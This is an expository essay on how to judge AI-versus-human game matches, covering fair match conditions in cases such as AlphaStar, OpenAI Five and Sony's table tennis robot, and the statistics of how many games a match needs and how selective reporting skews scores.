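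One reply is that a fair match only has to remove the differences that could produce the result even if the claim were false. A Go program's lack of schooling, for example, does not stop it from being better at Go than a human. Canaan and Togelius accept much of this. They mainly object to inferring human-level intelligence from a win at a game, and they say that results under unequal conditions can still be valuable. They also note that speed and access to large amounts of information may be what people want in practical uses of AI.

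They quote a useful standard from Peter Stone and colleagues, who drew up conditions for a football match between humans and robots. The rules should preserve "the essence of the game", so that if the robots won, most people would agree that they had won at football. A robot should not run much faster than a person, for instance, and the robots should communicate only through sounds that humans could hear. What has to be equal then depends on the claim:

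| Claim | What has to be comparable | What may differ, if the organiser states it |
|---|---|---|
| It beats professionals under the official rules | Rules, equipment and umpiring | Senses, reaction time, training |
| It makes better decisions than professionals | Information, reaction time, precision, stamina | Amount of training, energy use |
| It learns the game as quickly as a person | Experience and prior knowledge | Energy use |
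| It has human-level intelligence | All seven dimensions, and probably more | Very little |

The reply succeeds for narrow claims but fails for the broadest one, where Canaan and Togelius are right. For claims in between, people will disagree about what a game should test. Quick reflexes are part of Dota 2 for human players, and a version slow enough to make them irrelevant would be a different game. A reasonable compromise is to limit the agent to the speed of good professionals, so that reflexes still matter but don't decide the match.

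Some differences that matter to the claim cannot be removed, such as stamina in Blade & Soul. An organiser can then either narrow the claim or vary the condition and see how much the score changes. DeepMind did something like the latter with AlphaStar, its StarCraft II agent, when it changed how much of the map the agent could see at once.

### Limits in matches of 2025 and 2026

Most of the limits Sony AI set for Ace, its table tennis robot, were physical. In Fortune's *Meet Ace the paddle wielding robot who just beat humans* (2026), Sony AI's president, Michael Spranger, said that the robot's speed and reach should be comparable to a skilled athlete's who trains at least 20 hours a week. "It's very easy to build a superhuman table tennis robot," he added, because a machine could suck in the ball and fire it back too fast for anyone to return.

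Ace also used standard equipment and official rules. Earlier table tennis robots often faced beginners or amateurs, with modified equipment that limited the speed and spin of the ball, according to Nature Asia's *Robotics* (2026). In its first formal test, in April 2025, Ace won three of five matches against elite players and lost both matches against professionals. A year later, it had beaten seven of the eight professionals in the new series at least once.

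Ace's sensing had no comparable limits. It tracked the ball with nine ordinary cameras and three systems that detect changes in the image, and could measure spin up to 700 times a second. Sony AI put its total delay at 20.2 milliseconds, compared with roughly 230 for elite players. A ball moving at 10 metres per second travels about 2.1 metres in the extra 210 milliseconds, which is most of the length of a 2.74-metre table. Good players make up some of this difference by reading an opponent's swing before the ball leaves the racket. Even so, Hirano's impression that Ace was already waiting wherever she hit the ball fits such a head start.

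The results therefore support the claim that a robot with a roughly human reach can beat professionals at table tennis, but they are much weaker evidence that it reads the game better than they do. The umpiring also varied. Five of the nine sessions were internal assessments without external umpires, although Sony AI says they followed official rules. In the four sessions with external umpires, Ace won every match against Hirano and Miyuu Kihara, half of those against Igarashi and a third of those against Ryuzaki.

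In another robot table tennis event, at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026, all the teams used the same robot body and tracking system, so the competition was mostly between their algorithms. The robots had no built-in vision and relied on ten motion-capture cameras around the table, according to Global Times' *Chinese robot rallies with Olympic champion Ding Ning* (2026).

At the opening ceremony, one of these robots kept up a 20-shot rally with Ding Ning, an Olympic champion. A team leader told Beijing News (新京报, *对打几十拍，机器人练成了乒乓球能手*, 2026) that she had been feeding the robot balls to make the rally last longer. She still sent them further to each side than he thought the robot was comfortable with, so the rally did show something about its movement. But she was not trying to win, and someone who saw only a highlight video could easily have thought she was.

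The League of Legends match that Musk proposed would restrict input much more tightly. His post, reproduced in *TLoL* (miscellaneousstuff, 2025), says that Grok 5 may look at the monitor only through a camera, with vision no better than 20/20, and may not react or click faster than a human. These human speed limits need to be stated as numbers. *Grok 5 wants to face the best LoL team* (Sheep Esports, 2025) took "human" to mean average human ability, but a limit based on professionals would allow a faster agent. A limit on clicking speed also wouldn't restrict how accurately Grok could click, and five copies of one model might coordinate in ways that no human team can.

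When Musk announced the idea, the date and detailed conditions were still open. After T1 accepted, Sheep Esports reported that most commentators favoured the team under Musk's limits. By early December 2026 there was no sign that the match had taken place. On December 1, Tesla and SpaceX streamed an AI called Groktimus playing the action game Diablo IV for three hours. Imperatrice (2026), in *L'IA de Tesla et SpaceX a passé trois heures à jouer*, reported that it worked from the game's images and used keyboard and mouse commands, much as Musk's rules would require. It played alongside humans rather than against them, so the stream showed that such an interface can work in real time but gave little indication of how well an AI using it would do against T1.

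## Telling a difference in ability from an effect of the setup

Organisers can rarely make every condition equal, so people often disagree about why one side won. A setup effect is any part of the result that comes from the match conditions rather than the ability being tested, so what counts as a setup effect depends on which ability the claim is about.

A mechanic who suspects several parts of an engine swaps them one at a time. Much the same method works for match results:

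1. Write down the result and the claim.
2. List the rival explanations, meaning conditions that could have produced the result even if the claim were false.
3. For each explanation, predict what would happen if that condition changed.
4. Check the predictions against existing records, such as replays and logs of the agent's actions.
5. Change one condition, keep everything else the same, and play again.

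Suppose an agent with very fast reflexes beats a professional 5–0. The organiser can then slow the agent to human speed and replay the match. The agent should do much worse if its reflexes explain the win, but score about the same if its decisions do. Replaying the match can't test an explanation that fits both results.

Keeping everything else the same is difficult when one of the players is human. Someone who plays five games against a fast agent and then five against a slowed one may do better in the second set only because of practice. Alternating between fast and slowed games spreads the practice more evenly.

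The organiser also has to decide whether the agent may train under the new condition. An agent that has always seen the whole map may play very badly if it suddenly sees only one screen at a time. Testing it this way shows how much it relies on seeing the whole map. To find out how well an agent can learn to play without that advantage, the organiser can train a new one under the limit, but the new agent may differ in other ways, such as having had less training.

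Some conditions matter only in combination. If moving the camera uses up an agent's allowed actions, a camera limit may hardly affect a fast agent but severely weaken a slow one. An organiser who suspects this has to test both fast and slow play, each with and without the camera limit.

### AlphaStar's wins in December 2018

In StarCraft II, two players each gather resources, build a base and an army, and try to destroy the other's base. They play in real time, with most of the map hidden. Each chooses one of three races, which have different units and call for different strategies. DeepMind trained its agent, AlphaStar, to imitate human games and then had hundreds of versions play one another in a league.

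In December 2018 AlphaStar beat the professional player TLO 5–0 and then, after another week of training, beat MaNa 5–0. Every game was Protoss against Protoss because DeepMind had trained AlphaStar only on that race. TLO normally played Zerg, so he may have lost because he was playing an unfamiliar race. If so, a Protoss specialist should have done better, but MaNa, one of the ten strongest Protoss players in the world, also lost every game. The comparison is imperfect because MaNa faced agents with more training, but an unfamiliar race cannot explain his loss.

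Other conditions of the match could have affected the result. AlphaStar received a list of units and their properties directly from the game. It could see everything its own units could see without moving a camera, and it gave orders without a mouse. *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) lists twelve factors that might have mattered and reports how twenty people rated them. They rated AlphaStar's peak speed and its view of the map highest, and the choice of map and of professional lowest. Asking people is a good way to collect explanations, but we can't tell from their ratings which explanation is right.

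DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019), attributed the system's wins over the professionals MaNa and TLO to better decisions about overall strategy and the control of individual units, rather than to faster clicking, faster reactions or the interface. The system averaged 277 actions per minute, while MaNa averaged 390 and TLO 678, and it took 350 milliseconds on average to react. It switched its attention between parts of the map about 30 times a minute, which was similar to the two professionals.

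These averages are weak evidence because a few seconds of fighting can decide a game. Five days later, DeepMind clarified that TLO's figure was so high partly because he used rapid-fire keys, and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

### Korzekwa's analysis of speed in combat

Korzekwa went through the replays to see what the players were doing when they were fastest. In the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar was slower by the usual measures. It averaged 180 actions per minute to MaNa's 270, and its fastest five seconds reached a rate of 495, compared with his 615. But MaNa peaked early in the game, while switching between his workers and his main building without giving either new orders. In the battle that probably won it the game, AlphaStar used its fastest actions to move units out of danger, concentrate fire on the most vulnerable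 enemies and time special abilities precisely.

Korzekwa also tested the effect of useless commands himself by playing two games against StarCraft's built-in AI and adding pointless clicks in one of them. The clicks raised his average from 50 actions per minute to 130, but he thought the two games went about equally well.

To find out how fast people can play during fights, he asked StarCraft fans on Reddit to name exceptionally fast professionals and collected 51 tournament replays that included them. He dropped files that were too old to open or that repeated players, maps or pairings of races, and analysed the remaining 15. For each player he recorded the three highest five-second peaks, noted whether each came during combat, and added two to four more five-second stretches of fighting. He examined AlphaStar's games against MaNa similarly.

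Outside combat, the professionals often reached 550 to 600 actions per minute. During combat their peaks mostly fell between 200 and 350, and Korzekwa found nobody clearly above 400–450 once he discounted spurious clicks and orders to build units. One professional won a tournament game with a combat peak of only 215. AlphaStar averaged over 400 for five seconds of combat on 14 occasions, and on six it stayed above 500 for more than five seconds. Its peak was close to 500 even in the slowest of its wins over MaNa.

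Korzekwa sets out several weaknesses in his method. He judged by eye whether players were mainly fighting, although he is not an expert at the game. The software sometimes misplaced events by a few seconds, which matters when the window is only five seconds long. He may also have missed some fast players because he relied on Reddit users. The fastest human bursts were the hardest to classify because they mixed fighting with orders to the base. These problems could easily move the human limit by 50 or so. They are less likely to account for all of the gap, especially since AlphaStar never misclicked.

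The analysis makes a good case that AlphaStar had a speed advantage, but it cannot show how the games would have gone without that advantage. Korzekwa thinks AlphaStar probably won through speed, but says this is harder to establish than many of DeepMind's critics supposed. The direct test would have been to limit the same agents to human speed in combat and have them play MaNa again.

The quality of AlphaStar's decisions is also hard to judge from the replays. *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration*, a report on a StarCraft community site, lists choices that professionals would question, such as building more workers than a base seemed to need. If those were mistakes, AlphaStar's speed probably made up for them. But DeepMind described building extra workers as a strategy that emerged during league training and strengthened the economy.

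### MaNa's win in January 2019

DeepMind announced the ten wins on January 24, 2019, during a live broadcast in which MaNa played one more game. He beat a new agent that saw about one screen's worth of the map at a time and had to use actions to look elsewhere. Canaan and Togelius saw the change as an effort to make the contest fairer. It also meant that MaNa beat a different agent from those that had won the earlier games.

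Korzekwa gives three possible explanations. The agent may have struggled to control the camera. It may have needed more training, since it had trained for seven days, half as long as the agents that beat MaNa in December. Or AlphaStar's agents may have had easily exploitable flaws all along, and MaNa had worked out how to use one by the sixth game.

There is some evidence for each explanation. This agent seemed less able than the December agents to deal with events on opposite sides of the map, and less willing to split its army, as one would expect of a player who can no longer see everything. Shorter training may also have mattered. The agents that beat TLO had, like this one, trained for about a week, and they lost 94% of their league games against the agents that later beat MaNa. The evidence for old flaws comes from how MaNa won. He harassed the agent with a tactic that it handled very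 badly. An agent learns to answer such a tactic only if another agent in the league uses it, and nobody outside DeepMind could tell whether any had.

Korzekwa suspects that the camera and the short training were mainly responsible, but DeepMind's own figures suggest otherwise. DeepMind had trained two new agents against the existing league, one with the camera limit and one without, and after seven days they were almost equally strong, with the camera agent slightly behind. Both had internal ratings above 7,000, while the agents that beat MaNa were just under that on DeepMind's chart. If those ratings carried over to games against people, neither the camera nor the shorter training should have weakened the agent much. Otherwise, the ratings are poor evidence for DeepMind's claim that the interface had made little difference in December.

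More games against MaNa could have separated the explanations:

| Replay | If the camera was to blame | If short training was to blame | If AlphaStar had old flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven days of training, whole map visible | The agent usually wins | The agent still struggles | The same harassment works |
| Fourteen days of training, camera limit | The agent still struggles | The agent usually wins | The same harassment works |
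| The December agents, unchanged | They usually win | They usually win | The same harassment works |

The test in the last row would have been the easiest to run, because DeepMind already had those agents. More than one explanation could be true. For instance, extra training might have removed the flaw if another agent had happened to find the same tactic.

The single game that MaNa did play could not distinguish between these possibilities, since all of them made a loss for the AI more likely. The result is also compatible with no change. If MaNa had a 20% chance of winning every game, he would lose the first five about a third of the time, and a win in the sixth would not be very surprising.

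### The speed and camera tests in *Nature*

Later that year, DeepMind's team published more systematic tests in the *Nature* paper *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019). The standard AlphaStar used a camera and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds. The team varied the action limit in a simplified version of their training, with one map and Protoss against Protoss. They then gave each agent an Elo rating, a number used to predict how often one player will beat another, based on 11,000 games against a fixed set of test agents.

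| Action limit, compared with the standard one | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,145 |
| 25% | 1,419 |
| 50% | 1,536 |
| 100% | 1,540 |
| 200% | 1,411 |
| No limit | 1,392 |

Halving the limit on the agent's rate of actions made almost no difference, while removing it made the agent worse. The paper's rating formula implies that the standard agent would win about 59% of games against the unlimited one. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that the faster agents may have spent their training refining how they controlled units in battle instead of learning varied strategies. Even at a tenth of the limit, or about one action every 2.3 seconds, the agent was rated far above the strongest AI built into the game, at 603.

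These results suggest that AlphaStar didn't need superhuman speed to play well, at least against other programs. They don't show whether the agents that beat MaNa in December 2018 needed it, because those were earlier versions with a looser action limit. People may also struggle with fast attacks in ways that programs don't, as they seem to have done against the aggressive agent in Blade & Soul.

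The team also tested various limits on a finished agent that had only learned to imitate people. It played against itself, and the standard limit did not reduce its chance of winning. This is unsurprising, because the agent had copied the pace of human play. Limiting the December agents, which had then learned from league games, would have been more informative.

To test the effect of the camera limit, Vinyals and colleagues compared two agents that had learned only from human games. The agent without the limit won 96% of its games against the strongest built-in AI, while the agent with the limit won 87%, losing about three times as often. The limit clearly made the game harder for an agent at that stage of training. DeepMind's January ratings suggest that further training could make up most of the difference, but both comparisons used computer opponents, so neither measures how much the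 limit mattered against MaNa.

Even a precise speed limit depends on what counts as an action. DeepMind explained in its October follow-up, *AlphaStar* (2019), that one of the agent's actions could combine selecting units, choosing an ability and picking a target. The game's own counter, which players use, can record that as three actions. The limit of 22 actions per five seconds is 264 per minute by DeepMind's count, but could appear as up to 792 on the game's counter. Moving the camera used one of the 22 actions but did not appear on the game's counter.

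Vinyals and colleagues set the limits in consultation with professional players and Blizzard, which makes StarCraft. TLO, who advised the team and is an author of the paper, said the new version felt very different from the one in the January broadcast and its control no longer seemed superhuman. MaNa also approved of the limits, but DeepMind quotes him as saying he could still spot some of AlphaStar's weaknesses. By then AlphaStar had trained for 44 days with the camera, so short training and an unfamiliar interface are less convincing explanations for any weaknesses he saw.

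### OpenAI Five's losses at The International 2018

OpenAI Five lost two games at The International the year before it beat the world champions. Less than three weeks before those losses, it had beaten a team of strong players at an event OpenAI called the Benchmark. Several conditions changed between the two events, so the results alone don't show that the professionals were too good for it.

| Condition | Benchmark, August 5, 2018 | The International, August 22–23, 2018 |
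|---|---|---|
| Opponents | Players in the top 0.05%, four of them with professional experience | One of the world's top 18 teams, then a group of Chinese stars |
| Choice of heroes | OpenAI Five chose its own, except in game 3 | A third party provided both line-ups |
| Couriers | One for each hero, which nobody could kill | One for the whole team, which opponents could kill |
| Result for OpenAI Five | 2–1 | 0–2 |

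The old courier rule suited OpenAI Five very well. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) explains that the AI's couriers kept bringing healing items, so its heroes could attack continuously. In a normal game, injured heroes have to stop fighting to recover. When the post appeared, on the day of the second loss, OpenAI Five had trained with a single courier for only six days.

The Benchmark came close to testing one condition, the choice of heroes. OpenAI (2018) reported that OpenAI Five chose its own heroes in the first two games and won both, in about 22 and 25 minutes. For the third game, OpenAI let the audience choose the agent's heroes, and they deliberately picked a bad line-up. OpenAI Five lost after almost 36 minutes, against the same human team on the same day.

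The humans had two games' more practice by then, and a single game is weak evidence. But OpenAI had also trained the agent to estimate its chance of winning from any position, and its estimates before each of the three games were 95%, 76.2% and 2.9%. Human observers had thought the first pair of line-ups was about even. So choosing good heroes was probably a substantial part of OpenAI Five's strength. That is a setup effect if the claim is only about how well the agent plays once the game starts, but not if the claim covers the whole game, since choosing heroes is part of Dota.

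The same estimates might have helped to explain the losses at The International, but they were no longer reliable. In a forum thread about the matches, the pseudonymous writer gwern quotes OpenAI's Greg Brockman as saying that this part of the system had got worse, probably because the team had stopped training it in order to concentrate on play. OpenAI could instead have had the agent play both sides of each match-up many times. If each line-up won about half the games, the choice of heroes would be less likely to explain the losses, although people may get more or less out of a given line-up than the agent does.

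After the second loss, OpenAI wrote that it did not believe the change to the courier rules was responsible, and that the system needed more training, bug fixes and the removal of its last hand-written parts. Two days later, in The Outline's *Researchers want to make an AI that can destroy human beings*, Brockman said that one key difference from earlier matches was the strength of the professionals. He also mentioned the line-ups and the end of the healing advantage, and said that the team had put its chances at 30–40% beforehand. That estimate makes the losses unsurprising, but it does not show which of the changes mattered most.

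After the first game, The Register (2018) offered another explanation, that OpenAI Five seemed to lack the humans' long-term strategy. Both games were long, at about 51 and 45 minutes, and OpenAI said its agent had a good chance in each for the first 20 to 35 minutes. Berner and colleagues later described a pattern that fits this explanation. Early in training, the agent put big group fights ahead of gathering resources, and it either won quickly or fell behind and could not recover. They also tested planning by continuing to train the same skilled agent while changing only its time horizon, which determines how much weight it gives to rewards far in the future. Agents with longer horizons won more often, up to the longest tested, 6 to 12 minutes.

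However, the rule change may have partly caused the weak long-term play. A team that can no longer heal all the time has to decide when to retreat and when to save its strength, and six days may not have been enough to relearn that. To separate the two explanations, OpenAI could have restored the old couriers and kept the opponents and line-ups the same. A match against the Benchmark team under the new rules would have shown how much of the change in results came from facing better players.

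When OpenAI Five beat the world champions the following April, OpenAI attributed the improvement to training with eight times as much computation. The new version won 99.9% of its games against the 2018 one. That is a much cleaner comparison than two matches against different people, but OpenAI noted that it was biased because the games used a newer release of Dota that the older version had never trained on. The April win also shows that an agent of this kind can beat top professionals without the extra couriers, but the rule change could still have hurt the 2018 version, which had trained with it for six days.

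### When people learn to beat a frozen agent

A setup can also favour the human. In the interview with The Outline, Brockman recalled a semi-professional who tested an early one-against-one Dota bot. After the first few games, the tester beat it every time and said he was improving faster than it was. He blamed the bot's losses on its strange, apparently useless habits. A week later he lost to it and never beat it again, although it still had those habits.

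Self-play removes only the weaknesses that copies of the agent exploit, so Brockman went too far in concluding that the habits could not have mattered because training would otherwise have removed them. Still, the story does show how a human's win can depend on when the agent stops learning. Only the player could adapt during the first session, but by the next week the bot had also had a chance to improve.

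Whether a human's win after many games against a frozen agent is a setup effect depends on what learning the claim covers. If the claim is that the agent beats professionals who have never met it, a professional's win in the fiftieth game is weak evidence against it, because that player has learned from the first 49. The win is also weak evidence if the agent would normally keep learning and the organiser froze it only for the match. But if the developers plan to release a frozen agent, players will be able to study it for as long as they like, so a loss to someone who has done so shows a real limit of the agent.

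People also learn during matches against each other, but their opponents usually adapt. Korzekwa points out that professionals do not win tournaments by getting an opponent to repeat an obvious mistake. A human who loses twice to one trick will normally try something else in the third game. If the claim is that an agent is as good as a professional over a long series, the match should also measure its inability to adapt.

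An organiser can also test what the human has learned. If a newcomer can win after a short explanation of the trick, the original player has found a blind spot. If the original player has instead become better at the game, like the professional who practised for hundreds of games against OpenAI's 2017 bot, the improvement should carry over to other strong opponents. The developers can also train the agent further and let the same player try again. If the trick stops working, the training fixed the weakness, though the earlier version still had it.

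AlphaStar's matches went to the other extreme. TLO and MaNa played eleven games between them against eleven different agents. If MaNa noticed a bad habit in one game, he could not be sure that his next opponent shared it. DeepMind described the final AlphaStar as a mixture of the league's most effective strategies, and a player who varies their strategy at random is a legitimate opponent. However, DeepMind drew the agents without replacement, whereas a player choosing at random for each game would sometimes repeat one.

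The December results are therefore evidence about AlphaStar as a changing group of agents. They are much weaker evidence about how any one of those agents would have fared in a five-game match, when MaNa could have used in the second game what he learned in the first. AlphaStar's later games on StarCraft's public ladder, played under anonymous accounts, had the same limitation. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledged that those games did not directly measure how easily people could exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly.

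## How many games are needed

Even under well-chosen conditions, a match must be long enough for its score to support the claim. When two evenly matched players play two games, one of them will win both half the time, so a 2–0 win is weak evidence that the winner is better.

### From a score to a lower bound

If an agent has the same chance *p* of winning every game, there are no draws, and no game affects another (the binomial model), its chance of winning all *n* games is *p*ⁿ. An agent that wins half its games in the long run has a 3% chance of winning five in a row, and one that wins 60% has an 8% chance.

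We can also work backwards from a score to the win rates that could plausibly have produced it. By convention, a win rate is implausible if it would give a result at least this good less than 5% of the time. After *n* wins in *n* games, the lowest plausible rate satisfies

*p*ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 0.05^(1/*n*).

This is the one-sided 95% lower bound on the true win rate. *Pass-Fail Testing* defines such a bound as one that falls at or below the true probability at least 95% of the time. The 95% therefore describes the method, not the chance that this particular agent's true win rate is above its bound.

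If the agent lost some games, we use the chance of doing at least as well as it did. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1. If its chance of winning each game was *p*, its chance of winning at least four of five was 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵, which equals 0.05 when *p* is about 0.34.

| Score | Example | Lower bound on win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2–0 | OpenAI Five against the world champions, OG, 2019 | 22% |
| 4–1 | AlphaGo against Lee Sedol, 2016 | 34% |
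| 5–0 | AlphaStar against MaNa, December 2018 | 55% |
| 10–0 | OpenAI's one-against-one bot against Arteezy, 2017 | 74% |
| 16–4 | Obscuro against the top Fog of War chess player | 60% |
| 60–0 | AlphaGo Master, a later AlphaGo, against professionals | 95% |

AlphaGo and Obscuro both won 80% of their games, but only Obscuro's 16–4 score is strong evidence against an even match. Zhang and Sandholm calculated that two equal players would produce a result at least that lopsided, in either direction, only 1.2% of the time. AlphaGo's 4–1 score doesn't suggest that AlphaGo was the weaker player, but ruling that out requires other evidence, such as the later 60–0 run.

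Organisers should also say whether a bound is one-sided. A two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, which lowers the bound for a 5–0 score from 55% to 48%.

### The rule of three

For an agent that has not lost, it is often more natural to ask how high its loss rate could be. Call that rate *q*. The chance of no losses in *n* games is (1 − *q*)ⁿ, and setting this to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives

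*n* × ln(1 − *q*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When *q* is small, ln(1 − *q*) is close to −*q*, so *q* is about 3/*n*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication. For smaller numbers, the exact upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives for small medical trials. After ten straight wins, the rule gives 30% and the exact formula gives 26%. After sixty, both give about 5%.

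Supporting the claim that an agent loses at most one game in a hundred takes about 300 games without a loss, which is far more than any exhibition match includes.

Showing that an agent is better than its opponent takes fewer games, but the number depends heavily on how much better it is. For an 80% chance that the lower bound on its win rate is above 50%, a match needs about 16 games if the agent's true win rate is 80%, 40 if it is 70%, 160 if it is 60% and 620 if it is 55%. Halving the agent's edge over 50% roughly quadruples the number of games. Formats that stop once one side has won two or three games are a poor choice for this purpose, and playing all the scheduled games takes little extra effort.

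### When games are not independent repeats

Clopper–Pearson, the general method behind these bounds, requires that each trial have two possible outcomes, that the chance of success stay constant and that the trials be independent (*A Maximum-Entropy Method to Estimate Discrete Distributions from Samples Ensuring Nonzero Probabilities*). Matches against people rarely meet all three conditions.

Playing the same opponents repeatedly causes trouble when the claim is about a group. Suppose an agent beats five professionals ten times each. If we treat the 50 wins as independent, the lower bound is 94%. But if each result depends entirely on who is playing, the organiser has really made only five observations, and the bound is 55%. Survey statisticians handle the cases in between with an effective number of games,

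*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*),

where *m* is the number of games per player and *ρ* measures how alike one player's results are, from 0 to 1. If *ρ* is 0.2, the 50 games are worth about 18. A 50–0 score can't tell us what *ρ* is, because nobody's results differ from anybody else's. An organiser who wants to make a claim about professionals in general should usually recruit more of them instead of playing more games against each.

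If an agent always makes the same move in the same position, an opponent who repeats their own moves will replay the same game. Two such agents that swap sides will produce only two distinct games, even in a match of a thousand. Varying the starting positions helps, and so does checking the records for duplicates. A human who wins the same game twenty times has found only one way to win, although it may well be an exploit.

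People also learn as they play. After OG lost 2–0 to OpenAI Five, the OG player N0tail said in an interview that his team would surely win at least one game out of five. Irpan quotes him as adding that over 50 games they would start winning "very very reliably". If he was right, the agent's chance of winning would have fallen during a longer match. The bound for an unbroken run of wins would still hold, but only for the agent's average chance over the games played, because uneven chances make a clean sweep less likely than equal chances with the same average. An agent with a 90% chance in one game and 50% in the next wins both 45% of the time, while one with 70% in each wins both 49% of the time. The bound does not apply to the next game, by which time the human may know much more. Publishing results in the order of play helps readers look for a trend.

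### Adding up different versions

Sumail's games against OpenAI's 2017 bot show what can go wrong when a score combines several versions of an agent.

| Bot that Sumail played | Score, bot first | Lower bound on the bot's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| August 10 version | 6–0 | 61% |
| August 9 version | 1–2 | 2% |
| Both together | 7–2 | 45% |

The combined figure describes neither bot. If OpenAI had kept only the total, nobody could have seen that Sumail won two of his three games against the older one. The difference between the versions may not fully explain his better results, since OpenAI lists those games after his six losses to the newer bot, and he may have learned from the losses. But he probably would not have won two of three if both bots were as strong as the 6–0 score suggests.

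### Which games people hear about

A bound also assumes that nobody chose the score because it was good. If an agent exactly as strong as its opponents plays five private two-game series, and its developers announce only the best one, they will have a 2–0 win to announce about 76% of the time.

According to Irpan, OpenAI announced after the OG match that OpenAI Five had also won three private series against professional teams, all 2–0. Including these games makes its record 8–0 and raises the bound from 22% to 69%. Including them is justified only if the same version played all four series and did no worse in any other private series.

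Choosing when to go public has a similar effect. Developers wait until their agent does well in practice. The public match is still fair evidence if they report it whatever the outcome, but they should not count the practice wins that persuaded them to hold it toward the result, because they would have kept training if those games had gone badly.

Stopping after a good run can make an ordinary agent look excellent. If an agent and its opponent are evenly matched and the organiser ends the match once the agent is three games ahead, the agent will reach that lead within twenty games about half the time. The published score might then be 3–0, 4–1 or 5–2. Organisers can prevent this by setting the number of games beforehand, along with the other choices that could change the result.

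| Fix before the first game | Publish afterwards |
|---|---|
| The agent's version and settings | The version that played each game |
| The number of games or the closing date | Every game, in order |
| How to treat forfeits, crashes and practice games | Any excluded games, with reasons |
| How to count draws | Wins, draws and losses separately |
| The statistical method, including any correction for luck | The uncorrected result as well |

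*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) follows most of this advice. Generals.io is an online strategy game in which players capture territory and hunt for a hidden enemy general. The researchers entered one fixed version of their agent on the public ladder for two months, and it won 946 of 1,147 rated games. They released all the replays and reported a lower bound with each win rate, such as 79% for a 13–0 record against an older bot. In a separate series against another bot, they counted a game lost to a connection failure as a loss. The agent also came first in all ten weekly standings, but they warn that these are one continuous record, not ten independent tests.

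For the two strongest humans, however, the researchers kept counting games after the two months had ended. This makes little difference to the agent's 189–67 record against Mithraaaa, for which the bound is 68%. But its record against shimatetsu was 32–18, with a bound of only 51%, and eight of those fifty games came after the two months. The choice of end date could therefore decide whether that bound is above 50%.

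### Ataraxos against Pim Niemeijer

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's Flag. A piece's type stays hidden until it battles an enemy piece. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) tested their program Ataraxos against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, over 20 games. They chose that number partly to give Niemeijer time to find weaknesses, and partly because good Stratego players have to randomise, so the weaker player wins more often than in chess. Niemeijer knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him, and they spread the games over three weeks so that he could rest and prepare. He received $1,000 for taking part and a further $100 for each win and $50 for each draw.

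Ataraxos won 15 games, drew four and lost one. Counting a draw as half a win, it scored 85%. The binomial model has no place for draws, so there are two ways to calculate a bound:

- Counting draws as failures to win gives 15 successes in 20 games and a lower bound of 54% on the chance of winning a game.
- Leaving draws out gives 15 wins in 16 games and a lower bound of 74% on the share of decisive games that Ataraxos wins.

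Both exclude an even match. Sokota and colleagues report that a player equally likely to win and lose would have less than a 0.026% chance of doing this well, which matches the calculation without draws. They add that the games were far from independent, because Niemeijer was learning about a frozen agent. That probably worked against Ataraxos, and another former world champion, Vincent de Boer, considered it a large handicap. AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer* provides all 20 games, so anyone can check whether Niemeijer's play improved.

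The same researchers' results in Barrage, a faster version of Stratego with eight pieces a side, are harder to interpret because their significance figure combines four 50-game series played by two versions of the program. An early version that did not search ahead played the first three series, and the full program played only the last. Against Niemeijer, the early version won 26 games, lost 21 and drew three. An evenly matched player would win at least 26 of the 47 decisive games more than a quarter of the time. The full program then beat him 31 to 14, with five draws, which is much stronger evidence for the version that matters.

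### Why poker takes so many hands

In poker, a player can make every decision correctly and still lose because of the cards. The amount won varies from hand to hand, so researchers measure average winnings per hand in thousandths of a big blind (mbb). The uncertainty in that average, called its standard error, is the standard deviation of the winnings from a single hand divided by the square root of the number of hands.

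In *AIVAT* (2016), Burch, Schmid and colleagues measured a standard deviation of about 13,000 mbb (thousandths of a big blind) per hand when two programs played heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a two-player game in which players can bet up to their whole stack. Professionals consider a win rate of 50 mbb per hand sizable. A match would need (2 × 13,000 / 50)², or about 270,000, hands for an average win of 50 mbb per hand to be two standard errors above zero.

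Real matches have run into this problem. In 2015, four professionals beat the program Claudico by 91 mbb per hand over 80,000 hands, and Burch and colleagues describe even that result as on the edge of statistical significance. Brown and Sandholm (2017) report that two years later their program Libratus beat four specialists by 147 mbb per hand over 120,000 hands, played in 20 days. The *p*-value was 0.0002 if the hands are treated as independent.

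Libratus changed during the match, though. Each night it worked out responses to about three of the bet sizes that had exposed the largest gaps in its strategy, and the humans adapted too. Brown and Sandholm suggest that because both sides adapted, treating the hands as independent is "not entirely inappropriate". Mutual adaptation may keep the average steadier, but it does not make the hands independent. The margin was large enough that Libratus very probably deserved its win, but the result applies to the program with its nightly updates, not to the strategy it used on any one day.

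### Removing some of the luck

Programs can play the same deal twice with their positions swapped, so that each gets the good cards once. Sokota and colleagues did this when they tested Ataraxos on the Chinese card game *dou dizhu*. A human would remember the cards, so researchers who test poker programs against people use a statistical correction instead.

Burch and colleagues' method, AIVAT, starts with a rough estimate of what each situation is worth. Suppose the last card has a one-in-four chance of helping the agent. The estimate for the hand is +300 if it does and −100 if it doesn't, for an average of 0. When the helpful card arrives, AIVAT subtracts 300 from the agent's result, and otherwise it adds 100. The correction averages zero, because ¼ × (−300) + ¾ × 100 = 0.

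The method makes similar corrections for the agent's own random choices, since the researchers know the probability of each one. It also averages over the other private cards the agent could have held while acting the same way. Better estimates remove more of the noise, but even poor ones leave the long-run average unchanged, because every correction is measured from the average of the same estimates.

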